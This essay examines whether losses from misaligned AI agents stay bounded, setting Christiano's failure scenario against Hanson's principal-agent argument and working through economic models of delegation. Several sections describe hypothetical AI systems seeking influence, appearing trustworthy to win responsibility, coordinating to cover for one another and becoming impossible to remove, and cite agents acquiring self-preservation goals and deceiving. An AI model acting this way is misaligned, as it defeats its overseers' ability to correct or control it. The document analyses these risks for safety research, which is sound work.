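# Are losses from misaligned AI agents bounded or catastrophic? Robin Hanson's principal-agent argument and the replies

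## Principals, agents and the origin of the dispute

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone else to do a job the way one wants it done. The principal is the person or body that delegates the task, and the agent is the person or AI system that carries it out. The problem arises when the two want different things and the agent knows more about the work than the principal does, as doctors know more than patients and managers know more than shareholders. Economists have built formal models of such relationships since the 1970s. Lawyers and political scientists use them too, and this research is called the principal-agent literature.

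Handing work to an AI system raises a similar difficulty. Developers train a system towards an objective they can write down, and if that objective leaves out something people care about, a capable system may sacrifice it to meet the objective. Computer scientists call this the alignment problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) equates it with what economics, law and political science call a principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the failures of AI agents have the same structure as the losses that economists study.

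If the comparison holds, it should help predict how bad losses from misaligned AI could get. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson drew a reassuring conclusion from it, which several AI researchers disputed. The dispute is partly about economics and partly about AI, but a fair amount of it comes from people measuring different losses.

### Selling a house

An estate agent's interests can differ from the seller's. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, illustrates this with figures. The usual commission was 6% of the price, but the seller's agent kept only about 1.5% after the buyer's agent and both agents' firms had taken their shares. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 today, or for 3.7% more ($311,100) after another week or so on the market. Waiting would earn the seller an extra $10,434 after commission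 and the agent an extra $167. If another week of advertising and showings costs the agent more than $167, the agent does better by urging the seller to take today's offer. The seller hired the agent partly because they didn't know the local market well, so they can't easily tell whether this advice serves them or the agent.

The 3.7% figure comes from *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008), which compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. The data covered about 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago in the 1990s, including roughly 3,300 in which the agent was the owner. The agents' own houses stayed on the market 9.5 days longer and sold for 3.7% more than comparable ones. As the NBER digest reports, the premium was 4.3% in neighbourhoods where the houses varied a lot and 2.3% where they were much alike, so that a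 seller could estimate the price from neighbours' sales. It also fell from 4.9% in the early years of the web to 3.2% in the later 1990s, as sellers began to look up prices for themselves. The comparison cannot control for everything about a house, but if agents simply owned nicer homes, it would be hard to explain why the premium shrinks when sellers know more.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. That authority matters because it makes it possible for the agent to decide badly. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, used a broader definition that counts as an agent anyone whose choice affects somebody else's welfare. Under this definition, a careless driver is the agent of whoever gets hit, and a polluter is the agent of society,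 which Arrow conceded was an odd use of language. The narrower definition is the useful one for a dispute about delegated work, and harm to third parties, such as the driver's victim, needs separate treatment.

Arrow also sorted agency problems into two types. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot work it out from the result, because luck plays a part as well. A house may sit unsold because the agent made no calls or because mortgage rates went up. With *hidden information*, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may watch every move and still not know whether it was the right one. The seller hears the agent recommend an offer, but only the agent knows what similar buyers have been paying. (Textbooks often call the two "moral hazard" and "adverse selection", names borrowed from insurance that Arrow thought fitted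 only special cases.)

Both sides can spend money to narrow the gap between what the agent does and what would be best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling call the principal's spending *monitoring costs*, which include the cost of anything that keeps the agent in line, such as pay schemes, budget limits and operating rules. Paying for an independent valuation of the house would count. *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance on a guarantee to make good any harm. Some gap nearly always remains because perfect assurance is never free, and the money value of that gap is the *residual loss*. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of the three *agency costs*. A closely related quantity, *agency loss*, measures only the principal's shortfall compared with what a perfectly faithful agent of the same ability would deliver.

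The remaining term is *agency rent*, which is what the agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Suppose the seller wants the roof mended before the sale. The job will cost the roofer either $2,000 or $3,000, and only the roofer can tell which. A seller who must have the roof done has to offer $3,000, and if the job turns out to be the easy one, the roofer keeps the extra $1,000 as rent. The seller could avoid paying the rent by offering $2,000, but then the roof might stay broken. Arrow applies the same logic to a utility company that cannot tell its heavy users from its light ones. The company does best by supplying light users with less than they would willingly pay for, because this makes heavy users less tempted to pose as light ones. Part of a principal's loss may therefore go to the agent as rent,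 while another part is waste that benefits no one.

### Christiano's two-part scenario

Paul Christiano's forecast *What failure looks like* (2019) set off the dispute. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, supposed that firms and governments have put AI to work throughout the economy, and that nobody has solved "intent alignment", roughly the problem of building systems that try to do what people want. He set aside the familiar scenario in which a single malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

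The first part is about measurement. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many forms of persuasion and keep whichever works. If I want to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error won't work, because no quick test shows whether I have succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue other goals. People will try to bridge the gap with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from what people want over time. Police forces can reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security by preventing crime, but eventually suppressing complaints and hiding failures becomes more effective. He also expects investors to own shares in ever more profitable companies while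 surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money is having an effect on the world.

For a while people notice these problems and fix the proxies. But as the system grows more complicated, the fixes become too hard for humans to work out unaided, so people leave those to trial and error too, again with a measurable target. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Everyone may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for some time. Christiano calls this gradual loss of human control "going out with a whimper".

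The second part concerns influence-seeking, which is behaviour that expands an agent's own resources and power, whatever its final goal. Training searches through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If some of them combine a good understanding of the world with a tendency to seek influence, they would score well too, since doing well in training is an excellent way to be put in charge of things. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often this would happen. One reason for worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training gradually modifies behaviour that already succeeds, so a system might come to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would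 appear by default.

Once present, influence-seeking behavior would be hard to remove. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy rewards them for seeming so, whether or not they are. Suppression works only while the overseer understands more than the system it oversees, and when people have to automate the overseers, the same pressures act on the overseers too. Early on, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. If people become good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to prompt a serious response.

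Christiano calls the end of this scenario "going out with a bang". It comes once society depends so heavily on these systems that it could not recover from a *correlated failure*, in which many of them fail together from a common cause. At that point an influence-seeking system no longer gains influence by continuing to behave well. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off the first few breakdowns, these disturb the conditions that other systems rely on, and the failures cascade. For Christiano, this differs from an ordinary disaster because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people cannot get rid of them. He also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens.

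Christiano remarked that, in the short run, the forces taking control away from people would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions, and Hanson took up that comparison.

### Four measures of loss

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson defines agency rents as the extra that agents earn when others cannot see everything the agents know and do. He defines agency failure as getting less of what one wants from the agent, and notes that this can happen without any increase in rents. Becoming "actually" worse off, which he took to be Christiano's fear, goes further than agency failure. Harm to outsiders is a fourth quantity, and the house sale example can be used to distinguish all four.

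One is the agent's rent. If the extra week would have cost the estate agent $400, then rushing the sale saves $400 but forgoes $167 of commission, leaving the agent $233 ahead. The seller's agency loss on the same sale is $10,434. The agent does not receive the difference, so measuring only the agent's gain would miss nearly all of the damage.

Hiring an agent who rushes the sale can still be worthwhile, depending on what the seller could have netted alone. The rushed sale leaves the seller with $282,000 after commission, against $292,434 with a faithful agent. Hiring this agent was still worth $2,000 if the seller could have netted only $280,000 alone, but it was a mistake if the seller could have netted $285,000. According to the NBER digest, agents' other services may well be worth the commission despite the distortion. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines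 the same comparison for AI: when an imperfectly aligned system is good enough to be worth delegating to.

Agents can also harm people other than their principals. An estate agent who hides a leaking boiler may serve the seller perfectly, with an agency loss of zero, and still poison the buyer. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) similarly distinguishes an owner who loses control of a firm from one who loses control of a plane or a nuclear power plant, where bystanders can get hurt. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes this kind of harm in an economic model. In the model, as firms' AI agents divert more computing capacity from their proper work, a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output becomes more likely. Investors allow for this risk when deciding how much AI to install, but ignore what their own installations add to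 it.

Let *F* be what the principal would have with a faithful agent, *A* what the principal actually has, and *N* what the principal would have without delegating. The agency loss is *F* − *A*. A *bounded loss* is no larger than *F* − *N*, the gain a faithful agent would have brought, so *A* is at least as large as *N*. This definition compares one principal's outcomes with and without delegation, and does not cover rents or effects on outsiders. A *catastrophic loss* leaves people far worse off than if they had not delegated, or permanently removes most of their influence over the future.

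A loss can be neither bounded nor catastrophic, as when a seller who uses an agent ends up with $3,000 less than a private sale would have brought. Losses can also be both. Every principal might gain from delegating, given that all the others do, while the harm they impose on one another leaves them far worse off than if nobody had delegated. Or people might grow richer but permanently lose most of their say in what happens, which Christiano later indicated was closer to the original worry.

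Christiano published the scenario in March 2019. Hanson answered in April, arguing that agency losses generally grow only in step with the value of the work, and Christiano and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments. On 22 May, Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) gave the example of monarchs whose own advisers had deposed them. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, with help from several economists, reviewed the principal-agent literature and reported in February 2020 on how much of it applies to AI. Hanson restated the sceptical case in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* in June 2022, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied at length. Economists' own models of AI agents came later, and Pinter's paper, dated 25 November 2026, cites three of them. Ely and Szentes (2025) treat AI as self-propagating software under natural selection. Chassang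 (2026) examines whether alignment with human welfare survives in populations of interacting agents. Bergemann and colleagues (2026) study how to design rewards for an agent whose preferences and capabilities are unknown.

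## Hanson's argument that losses grow only in step with the work

Before he replied to Christiano, Hanson had spent years disputing a different fear, that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it took over the world in a weekend. He argued from the economics of growth that nearly all past innovation arrived in small steps, spread over many industries and places. His reply to Christiano, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, draws instead on the economics of delegation. Its argument has four premises.

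1. Agents can earn rents, and principals can get less than they wanted, when neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything an agent knows and does.
2. These rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.
3. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, but greater intelligence in the agent, other things equal, is not one of them.
4. Economists usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and their models still tend to give modest rents and losses.
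5. So anyone who says that AI agents will be radically different has to supply the argument.

Premise 1 is standard. In their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) add that a principal whose aims differ from the agent's can still write a contract that controls the agent perfectly if the agent has no private information. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* concludes that misaligned values are not enough to create a principal-agent problem in the economists' sense.

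It is less clear how far the aims of AI agents differ from those of their users. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though this is likely to change once they act for many people and for one another. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites evidence that agents built on language models already acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive.

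### A constant share of a growing total

Premise 2 is *proportional scaling*. Let *V* be the value that a perfectly faithful agent would add, and let λ be the share of it that the principal loses through agency problems. The principal's net gain is then

(1 − λ)*V*.

Suppose a faithful agent would add 100 and the principal loses 20, so λ is 20%. If a more capable agent doubles *V* to 200 and λ stays the same, the loss doubles to 40, but the principal's net gain rises from 80 to 160. As long as λ stays at 20%, the principal always gains from a more capable agent, however large *V* becomes.

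Christiano's scenario, as Hanson read it, requires something much worse than a growing loss. With *V* at 200, λ could triple to 60% and the principal would still net 80, the same as with the less capable agent. The principal would be worse off than with no agent only if the loss exceeded 200, which means a λ above 100%. In a catastrophe where the principal owned 1,000 beforehand and ended up with nothing, the loss would be 1,200, or six times the value of the work.

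Hanson gave no data for proportional scaling and said only that it was easy to believe. The assumption also leaves open how large λ is to begin with. In the house sale described earlier, a seller who could have netted $280,000 alone stood to gain $12,434 from a faithful agent but lost $10,434 of that in the rushed sale, so λ was about 84%. For the seller who could have netted $285,000 alone, a faithful agent was worth only $7,434, so the same $10,434 loss made λ about 140%.

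An ordinary estate agent can therefore push λ past 100%, because the agent influences what happens to a house worth far more than the agent's own work. The value of what an agent can affect limits the loss, and that value need not have much to do with *V*. A gardener and a financial adviser might each add $5,000 a year, but only the adviser can lose the client's savings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the authority that people grant an AI agent as adjustable. If they let it take more kinds of action without review, they spend less on monitoring, but more can go wrong. It is reasonable to guess that losses grow in proportion to the work while people hand over more work of the same kind, but not if they also hand over control of things they already have.

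The agents' rents also double under proportional scaling. Hanson acknowledged that AI agents paid more than they cost to run might save their earnings and eventually own most capital. He called this a well-known concern and set it aside because he did not think it was the one Christiano had raised.

### What makes agents harder to manage

Hanson listed the conditions under which economists find that delegation works badly. He didn't examine how AI would affect each one, but that is worth doing.

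| Condition on Hanson's list | Why it might make delegation harder | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge and actions | The principal cannot tell good work from bad, and rivals cannot undercut the agent | Agents act faster than people can follow, though software can log every step |
| Noise in the results, or between effort and results | Bad luck looks like bad work | People may delegate tasks whose results take years to judge |
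| Impatience and risk aversion | Future business counts for little, and an agent who fears bad luck resists payment by results | AI agents need not have either trait |
| Unique agents | The principal has no substitute to turn to | Developers can copy an agent cheaply, but few firms may own the best ones |
| Principals who can threaten extreme outcomes | Hanson gave no reason | Threats may mean nothing to an AI agent |
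| Agents who coordinate easily | They can cover for one another | Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than people do |

The item about threats is odd, because well-known results suggest the opposite. Holmstrom (1979) noted that a monitor with any chance of catching a slacking agent is nearly as good as watching the agent directly. Suppose slacking saves the agent $100 and is detected one time in a thousand, while honest work is never flagged. Any penalty above $100,000 removes the temptation, and an honest agent never has to pay it. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, gave conditions under which payment by results alone can come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome, through contracts that punish extremely poor results extremely harshly. Hanson may have had another effect in mind. But if severe threats do make agents easier to manage, AI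 is a problem case, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the standard remedy of incentive pay does not work on an artificial agent.

The critics' strongest objection within Hanson's own terms is based on hidden knowledge. Premise 3 compares a smarter agent with a duller one while holding everything else fixed, including the task and what the principal can see of it. In practice, the task and its visibility change with the agent's intelligence. A brilliant bookkeeper may soon be running the whole finance department, where the results are much harder for the owner to judge. Laffont and Martimort quote Arrow's remark that principals select agents for their specialised knowledge, and so can never hope to check their performance completely.

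Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, cite research finding that more complex and opaque tasks are harder to monitor and give the agent a larger rent. They would expect AI agents' rents to rise if smarter agents are harder to monitor or take on more complex tasks. In the notation above, λ would then rise along with *V* even if intelligence did no harm by itself. This still falls well short of catastrophe. If *V* tripled from 100 to 300 while λ rose from 20% to 50%, the principal's net gain would rise from 80 to 150.

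In a related comment to Hanson, Christiano said that most economists would model a more intelligent agent as a better-informed one. Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information cause agency failures, such as what agents know about their own ability and effort, and that there was no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that information. The example of the estate agents fits this reply poorly, because their advantage was knowledge of the local market, and a smarter agent could well have more knowledge of that sort. For example, an AI shopping agent might read sellers' pages that its user never opens, and the user would see only the orders it placed.

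Premise 4 is weaker than it looks. Hanson described the agents in economists' models as perfectly rational and so "infinitely smart". *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) similarly recommends treating AI agents as rational players, because the description will fit them better as they improve. But a rational agent in a model picks the best option from a list the economist wrote. If the only options are to work hard or slack off, an agent of any intelligence will choose one or the other. The models show that choosing perfectly between a few known options does limited harm, whereas much of the worry about AI is that more intelligence would give an agent more options.

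Premise 3 has a related problem. If nearly every model contains a perfectly rational agent, then economists have seldom varied the agent's intelligence, so the fact that they haven't found smarter agents to be worse is weak evidence.

### The twelve-year-old monarch

Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. The child can hardly audit the treasury or tell a good treaty from a bad one. If a gap in ability were enough to make delegation dangerous, the child should look for less intelligent ministers. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a smarter minister, or by choosing from candidates who had all become smarter. He found it even less obvious that the smartest possible ministers would leave the child as badly off as possible, and he suspected the opposite.

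In a later interview, Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson gave a more everyday example. He said that someone hiring a butler, a driver or an executive assistant would probably want a smart one, even though that person could in principle trick them better.

This seems right as far as it goes. A minister who doubles the harvest and steals a fifth of the gain is better than one who steals a fifth of a smaller gain. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* supports the general point but adds a qualification: a capable agent changes which problems come up as well as how well they are handled. A somewhat misaligned minister may be worth having because they can negotiate alliances that the child could not. But the same minister might also lead the kingdom into wars it would otherwise have avoided, and then even a minister with good judgement could be a bad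 choice.

Hanson's claim is also about averages, and a good average can include a small chance of disaster. Suppose the dull minister reliably brings the child monarch a net gain of 80. The brilliant one brings 160 in 99 reigns out of 100, and in the remaining one seizes a kingdom worth 5,000. The brilliant minister's average gain is 108.4, so the child does better on average by choosing him, but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything. Someone could accept everything Hanson said about the monarch and still think that risk unacceptable, particularly if the whole world were under one monarch. The thought experiment doesn't settle how often real ministers have seized power or what stopped the others.

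### Who has to make the argument

Hanson's critics raised different objections, and Christiano's was mainly that Hanson had misread him. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the problem was just that agency rents make AI systems collectively better off, which matters to people because they care about their share of influence over the future. On this account, the worry would remain even if all four premises were true. Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that the reply had baffled him because he had taken agency failure to be the whole point. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable given how Christiano had first stated his argument.

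Other critics objected to drawing conclusions about AI from the models. Shah pointed out that economists usually assume the principal is rational too and would never accept an arrangement worse than having no agent, so limited losses are built into the models. Armstrong objected that Hanson was relying on institutions strong enough to punish flagrant betrayal. Carlier and Davidson objected more generally that the models are brittle, because each describes a particular relationship in a highly structured setting and its conclusions can depend very sensitively on the details. According to the textbook *Contract Theory*, which they quote, economists have obtained very few general results about the best form of contract. They therefore doubt that there is any general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

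Carlier and Davidson had written that Hanson took the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. He replied that he had only said who should bear the burden of argument. He also complained that people have written thousands of critiques of economic theory for resting on unproven assumptions and reaching conclusions sensitive to them, though they could say the same of any theory in any field.

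Hanson is right that pointing at assumptions proves little, but brittleness is a more specific complaint about how much the answer changes when an assumption changes. An engineer who ignores air resistance can usually estimate how wrong the answer will be. In the monitoring example, if the penalty is unlimited, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a slacker is enough to nearly eliminate the loss. If the agent can pay only the $5,000 it owns, the expected penalty falls to $5, which is too little to offset the $100 temptation to slack. An economist who didn't know which version applied to AI agents could not say whether the loss would be large or negligible. This is a problem for anyone who bases a forecast on the existing models, including pessimists.

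Carlier and Davidson also accept that economic theory can be useful here. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, goes further and treats the economics of principal-agent problems, along with the law of agency, as a robust framework for dealing with AI agents. One can agree with Kolt without expecting the losses to be small, because a theory may identify sources of trouble, such as hidden actions, without being able to predict well how much trouble there will be. Similarly, Hanson remarked that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". That count shows that economists take delegation seriously, but it is little guide to how many of the papers compared agents of different intelligence.

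Everyday experience supports putting the burden of proof on the pessimists better than the models do. People constantly delegate to doctors, pilots and fund managers who know far more than they do, and it seldom ruins them, so it is fair to ask why AI should be different. A critic can answer by showing that AI worsens some of the conditions on Hanson's list enough to raise λ well above 100%. Showing only that the models leave things out would not be enough.

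Hanson thought that critics who believed the models were missing something should build better ones. Carlier and Davidson agreed that economists could make progress on the question of how large AI agents' rents would be, but in 2020 they could find no work on it.

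## Why standard economic models give limited losses

Hanson relied on the general finding that economists' models of delegation give modest rents and losses. A typical model, simple enough to solve by hand, shows how this result arises and how much of it depends on the economist's starting assumptions.

### Paying for effort that the principal cannot see

A task is worth *v* to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent succeeds with probability *p* if it works hard and with a lower probability *q* if it slacks. Working hard reduces the agent's payoff by *c*, which might represent tiredness or the value of whatever else the agent would rather be doing. The principal sees whether the task succeeded but not how hard the agent worked. The agent also has *limited liability*, which means that nobody can make it pay more than it owns. Here it owns nothing, so the principal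 can't fine it for failure.

The principal's only tool is a bonus, *w*, for success. On average, working hard brings the agent *pw* − *c* and slacking brings *qw*. The agent works hard only if *pw* − *c* is at least as large as *qw*, and the lowest bonus that achieves this is

*w* = *c*/(*p* − *q*).

The principal pays *pw* on average, of which *c* makes up for the agent's effort. The rest is the agency rent:

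*pw* − *c* = *qc*/(*p* − *q*).

This equals *qw*, the amount a slacker would collect on average through luck. Since the principal can't tell a lucky slacker from a hard worker, hard work has to pay at least as well as slacking.

Suppose *v* is 100, *c* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.4. The bonus has to be 25, so the principal pays 20 on average and the agent's rent is 10. The task brings in 80 on average, which leaves the principal 60. A faithful agent would do the same work for 10 and leave the principal 70. The agency loss is therefore 10, and all of it goes to the agent.

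Suppose instead that a slacker succeeds 60% of the time. Success is then weaker evidence of hard work, so the bonus has to rise to 50. The principal would pay 40 on average and keep only 40. The principal does better by paying nothing, letting the agent slack and keeping the average of 60 that still comes in. The agency loss is again 10, but this time nobody receives it, because hard work that would have added 20 in value at a cost of 10 doesn't get done.

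| Slacker's chance of success (*q*) | Bonus needed | Rent if the principal pays it | Principal keeps, with bonus | Principal keeps, without bonus | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The rent needed to induce effort climbs steeply as slacking gets harder to detect, but the principal's loss peaks at about 18, when *q* is near 0.52, and then falls because the principal stops paying for effort. When *q* is 0.7, hard work adds only as much as it costs, so even a faithful agent would be no better for the principal than a slacker.

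An AI system probably won't earn a wage, but Carlier and Davidson argue in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that this changes little. The agent could instead receive another resource it cares about, such as computing power, and its rent would be whatever computing power it had left over for its own purposes. The comparison makes sense only if the system has purposes of its own.

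### What happens when the stakes grow

If *v* and *c* both rise tenfold, to 1,000 and 100, so does every other amount in the example. The bonus is 250, the rent is 100, and the principal gets 600 instead of the 700 a faithful agent would deliver. The loss is ten times larger, but it is still one-seventh of what a faithful agent would deliver.

The loss stays a constant share of the task's value because the chances of success are fixed and the agent's temptation grows in step with the stakes. The worst the agent can do is let the task fail, which destroys no more than the task is worth. Even in this very simple model, a constant share is a special case. If the task becomes ten times as valuable but no more tiring, the bonus stays at 25 and the principal loses 10 out of 790, or about 1%. If the task becomes ten times as tiring too, and also harder to judge, so that *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.5,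 the loss is 167 instead of 100.

### The option to refuse

The limit on the principal's loss is more robust than proportional scaling, since it would hold whatever these numbers were. It comes from Shah's point that a rational principal would never accept an arrangement worse than having no agent. The principal chooses the best available arrangement, and one option is not to delegate. In the notation used earlier, *A* can't be less than *N*, so the share λ that the principal loses can't exceed 100%.

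That argument holds for an agent of any intelligence, even infinite, as long as the principal can predict what the agent will do under each arrangement. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson wrote that he knew of no support for an agency apocalypse in the large academic literature. But models that assume a rational and fully informed principal could not have provided such support.

The bound holds even if the agent can do enormous damage. Suppose the agent in the first example could also abandon the task and sell the principal's customer records, which would bring the agent 30 and cost the principal 1,000. A principal who knows this can raise the bonus from 25 to 50, which makes honest work worth 30 to the agent as well. The principal then keeps 40 instead of 60. If the records would fetch 100, the bonus would have to be 137.50 and the principal would lose 30 on average by hiring, so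 the principal doesn't hire. No one sells the records in either case, so the most the principal can lose because the agent has this option is the 60 it would otherwise have gained by hiring.

This protection depends on four assumptions:

- The principal knows what the agent can do. Someone who had never heard of the market for customer records would offer a bonus of 25 and lose the 1,000.
- The principal can really refuse, and refusing doesn't itself make things worse.
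- Somebody enforces the arrangement, so that the agent can't take the records without being hired.
- The harm falls on the principal. If selling the records hurt only the customers, the principal would have no reason to pay the extra bonus.

The bound, like Hanson's claim about the child monarch, applies to averages and allows a small chance of disaster. Carlier and Davidson consider a principal who suspects that an AI agent might do something catastrophic but can't say what. They suggest that in wartime, delegating could still be worth the gamble for that principal while making humanity worse off on average. They expected economic models to confirm this, but thought the relevant ones would be models of harm to outsiders, from a different branch of economics.

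### Why competition does not remove the rent

The loss in the first example went entirely to the agent as rent, so why doesn't another agent offer to do the work for less? The cryptographer Wei Dai put this question to Carlier and Davidson, who had written that agents would get some rents whenever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Dai expected agents to bid against one another until no rent was left, and pointed to a standard lecture model that had both conditions but no rent. Dai added that if rents appear only when agents face too little competition, they look more like monopoly profits, and it wasn't clear that they would apply to AI.

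Carlier and Davidson conceded the point about their wording and changed "will" to "could". They also replied that eliminating rents entirely would require near-perfect competition between agents, which hardly ever exists in practice. This reply understates how persistent rents can be, because in the model above the rent remains even under perfect competition.

Suppose a second agent, identical to the first, offers to do the job for a bonus of 20 instead of 25. It would then earn an average of 6 from working hard, after the cost of effort, and 8 from slacking. It would therefore slack, whatever it had promised, and the principal would end up with 32 instead of 60. A sensible principal would turn the offer down, so the bonus would stay at 25 however many such agents competed for the job.

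Giving the agent something to lose can remove the rent. If the agent owns 10, the principal can offer a bonus of 15 for success and demand a payment of 10 after failure. The gap between success and failure is still 25, so the agent still works hard, but average pay falls to 10, which just covers the effort. Each dollar the agent can put at risk reduces the rent by a dollar, until none is left. Dai was right that hidden effort alone need not produce rents. In this model, rents come from hidden effort combined with limited liability, and an AI agent that owns nothing would earn the largest rent.

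Competition can still lower the rent if the agents differ. Carlier and Davidson quote an early draft by the economists Bruno Biais and Augustin Landier, *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (2013), in which a principal who can hold an auction among several agents could pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so pay the smallest rent. In the example, that might be an agent for whom hard work costs 5 instead of 10, which would halve both the bonus and the rent. Carlier and Davidson thought this pressure might be stronger among AI agents because they are easy to copy. But copies of the same system all have the same incentive problem, so an auction among them would not lower the rent.

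### Accidents that cost more than the agent owns

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) models serious damage by an agent more carefully than the crude customer records example. One of its examples is the March 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas, after which an inquiry concluded that the company's leaders had not provided effective leadership on safety. Accidents like this can cost more than the managers own, and sometimes more than the firm is worth, so no fine can make those responsible bear the full damage.

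In the model, a manager runs a project for a principal, who might be a financier, an insurer or society at large. The project earns steady profits but occasionally has accidents, whose costs the principal bears. Taking care makes accidents rarer without ruling them out, but the principal can't see how much care the manager takes. The manager starts with no money and so has only future pay to lose. In effect, the best contract keeps a running balance of the manager's expected future pay, which grows while nothing goes wrong and drops after each accident.

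Suppose that carelessness is worth $1 million a year to the manager and causes one extra accident every ten years. To deter it, each accident must cost the manager at least $10 million in expected pay. A manager with a balance of $25 million still has $15 million at stake after one accident, but only $5 million after a second, which is too little to deter further carelessness. The principal therefore halves the project. Carelessness is then worth only $500,000 a year, so the remaining $5 million is enough to deter it.

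The principal shrinks the project only as a last resort, because doing so wastes profitable capacity. In the best contract, the principal also stops paying the manager after an accident and generally expands the project only after a long enough run without one. If the project can grow only very slowly, repeated cuts eventually reduce it to nothing, but it can grow without limit if accidents are rare enough compared with the pace of expansion.

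The $10 million depends only on the manager's temptation and on how much carelessness raises the accident rate, not on the size of the damage. The damage matters for whether the project is worth running. Biais and colleagues assume that profits comfortably exceed the average cost of accidents when the manager takes care. If the cost of keeping the manager careful would nevertheless make the project unprofitable, the principal doesn't start it. So the option to refuse limits the loss here as well, even though a single accident can cost many times what the agent owns.

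This supports Hanson better than the basic model does, because it shows that large damage and an agent with no money are not enough to produce a catastrophic loss. But the result is no evidence for proportional scaling, which Biais and colleagues assume. In their model, profits, accident costs and the manager's gain from carelessness all rise in proportion to the size of the project, an assumption they acknowledge making to keep the mathematics manageable. They show that if the gain from carelessness rose at a different rate, the principal would still have to shrink the project after some accidents, but the rest of the contract would be hard to solve for.

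The principal in these models also has powers that the operator of an AI system might lack. The principal can cut the project to any size immediately and at no cost, and can commit in advance to doing so even when both sides would later prefer to carry on. To do the same, an operator would need to be able to take authority away from an AI system after each accident. The accidents must also leave something behind, because if the first one destroys everything, there is no project left to shrink and no future pay to withhold.

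### Agents who choose work that is hard to supervise

In the models so far, the difficulty of supervising the agent is a fixed feature of the task. Biais and Landier (2020), in *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, let agents influence it. Each generation of investment managers works for two periods and chooses at the outset how complex a technique to learn. More complex techniques bring higher returns up to a point, but they take more effort to carry out properly, so investors must leave the managers a larger rent. Managers are not scarce, and investors set the terms of employment.

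Competition within a generation of managers doesn't keep their techniques simple, because an investor who has met one manager must spend some time or money to find another. If all the managers of a generation use equally complex techniques, any of them can go slightly further without making it worth the investor's while to look elsewhere. This is true even if the search takes very little time or money. Older managers, who learned simpler techniques, remain as rivals, but they are more expensive to motivate because they will soon retire. An investor can encourage a young manager's effort in both periods by promising one payment at the end of the second, which doesn't work with someone who has only one period left. Each generation can therefore choose somewhat more complex techniques than the one before.

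Suppose that investing $100 alone brings in $100 in each of two periods, and that everyone values second-period money at half as much. Investing alone is then worth $150. A manager can earn $125 in each period, worth $187.50, so a perfectly faithful manager would add $37.50. In a simple version of the model with these figures, the manager's rent might start at $6.25 and double with each generation to $12.50 and then $25, although the extra complexity adds nothing to returns. Another doubling, to $50, would leave the investor with $137.50, less than investing alone. The rent therefore stops at $37.50, where the investor is indifferent about hiring a manager.

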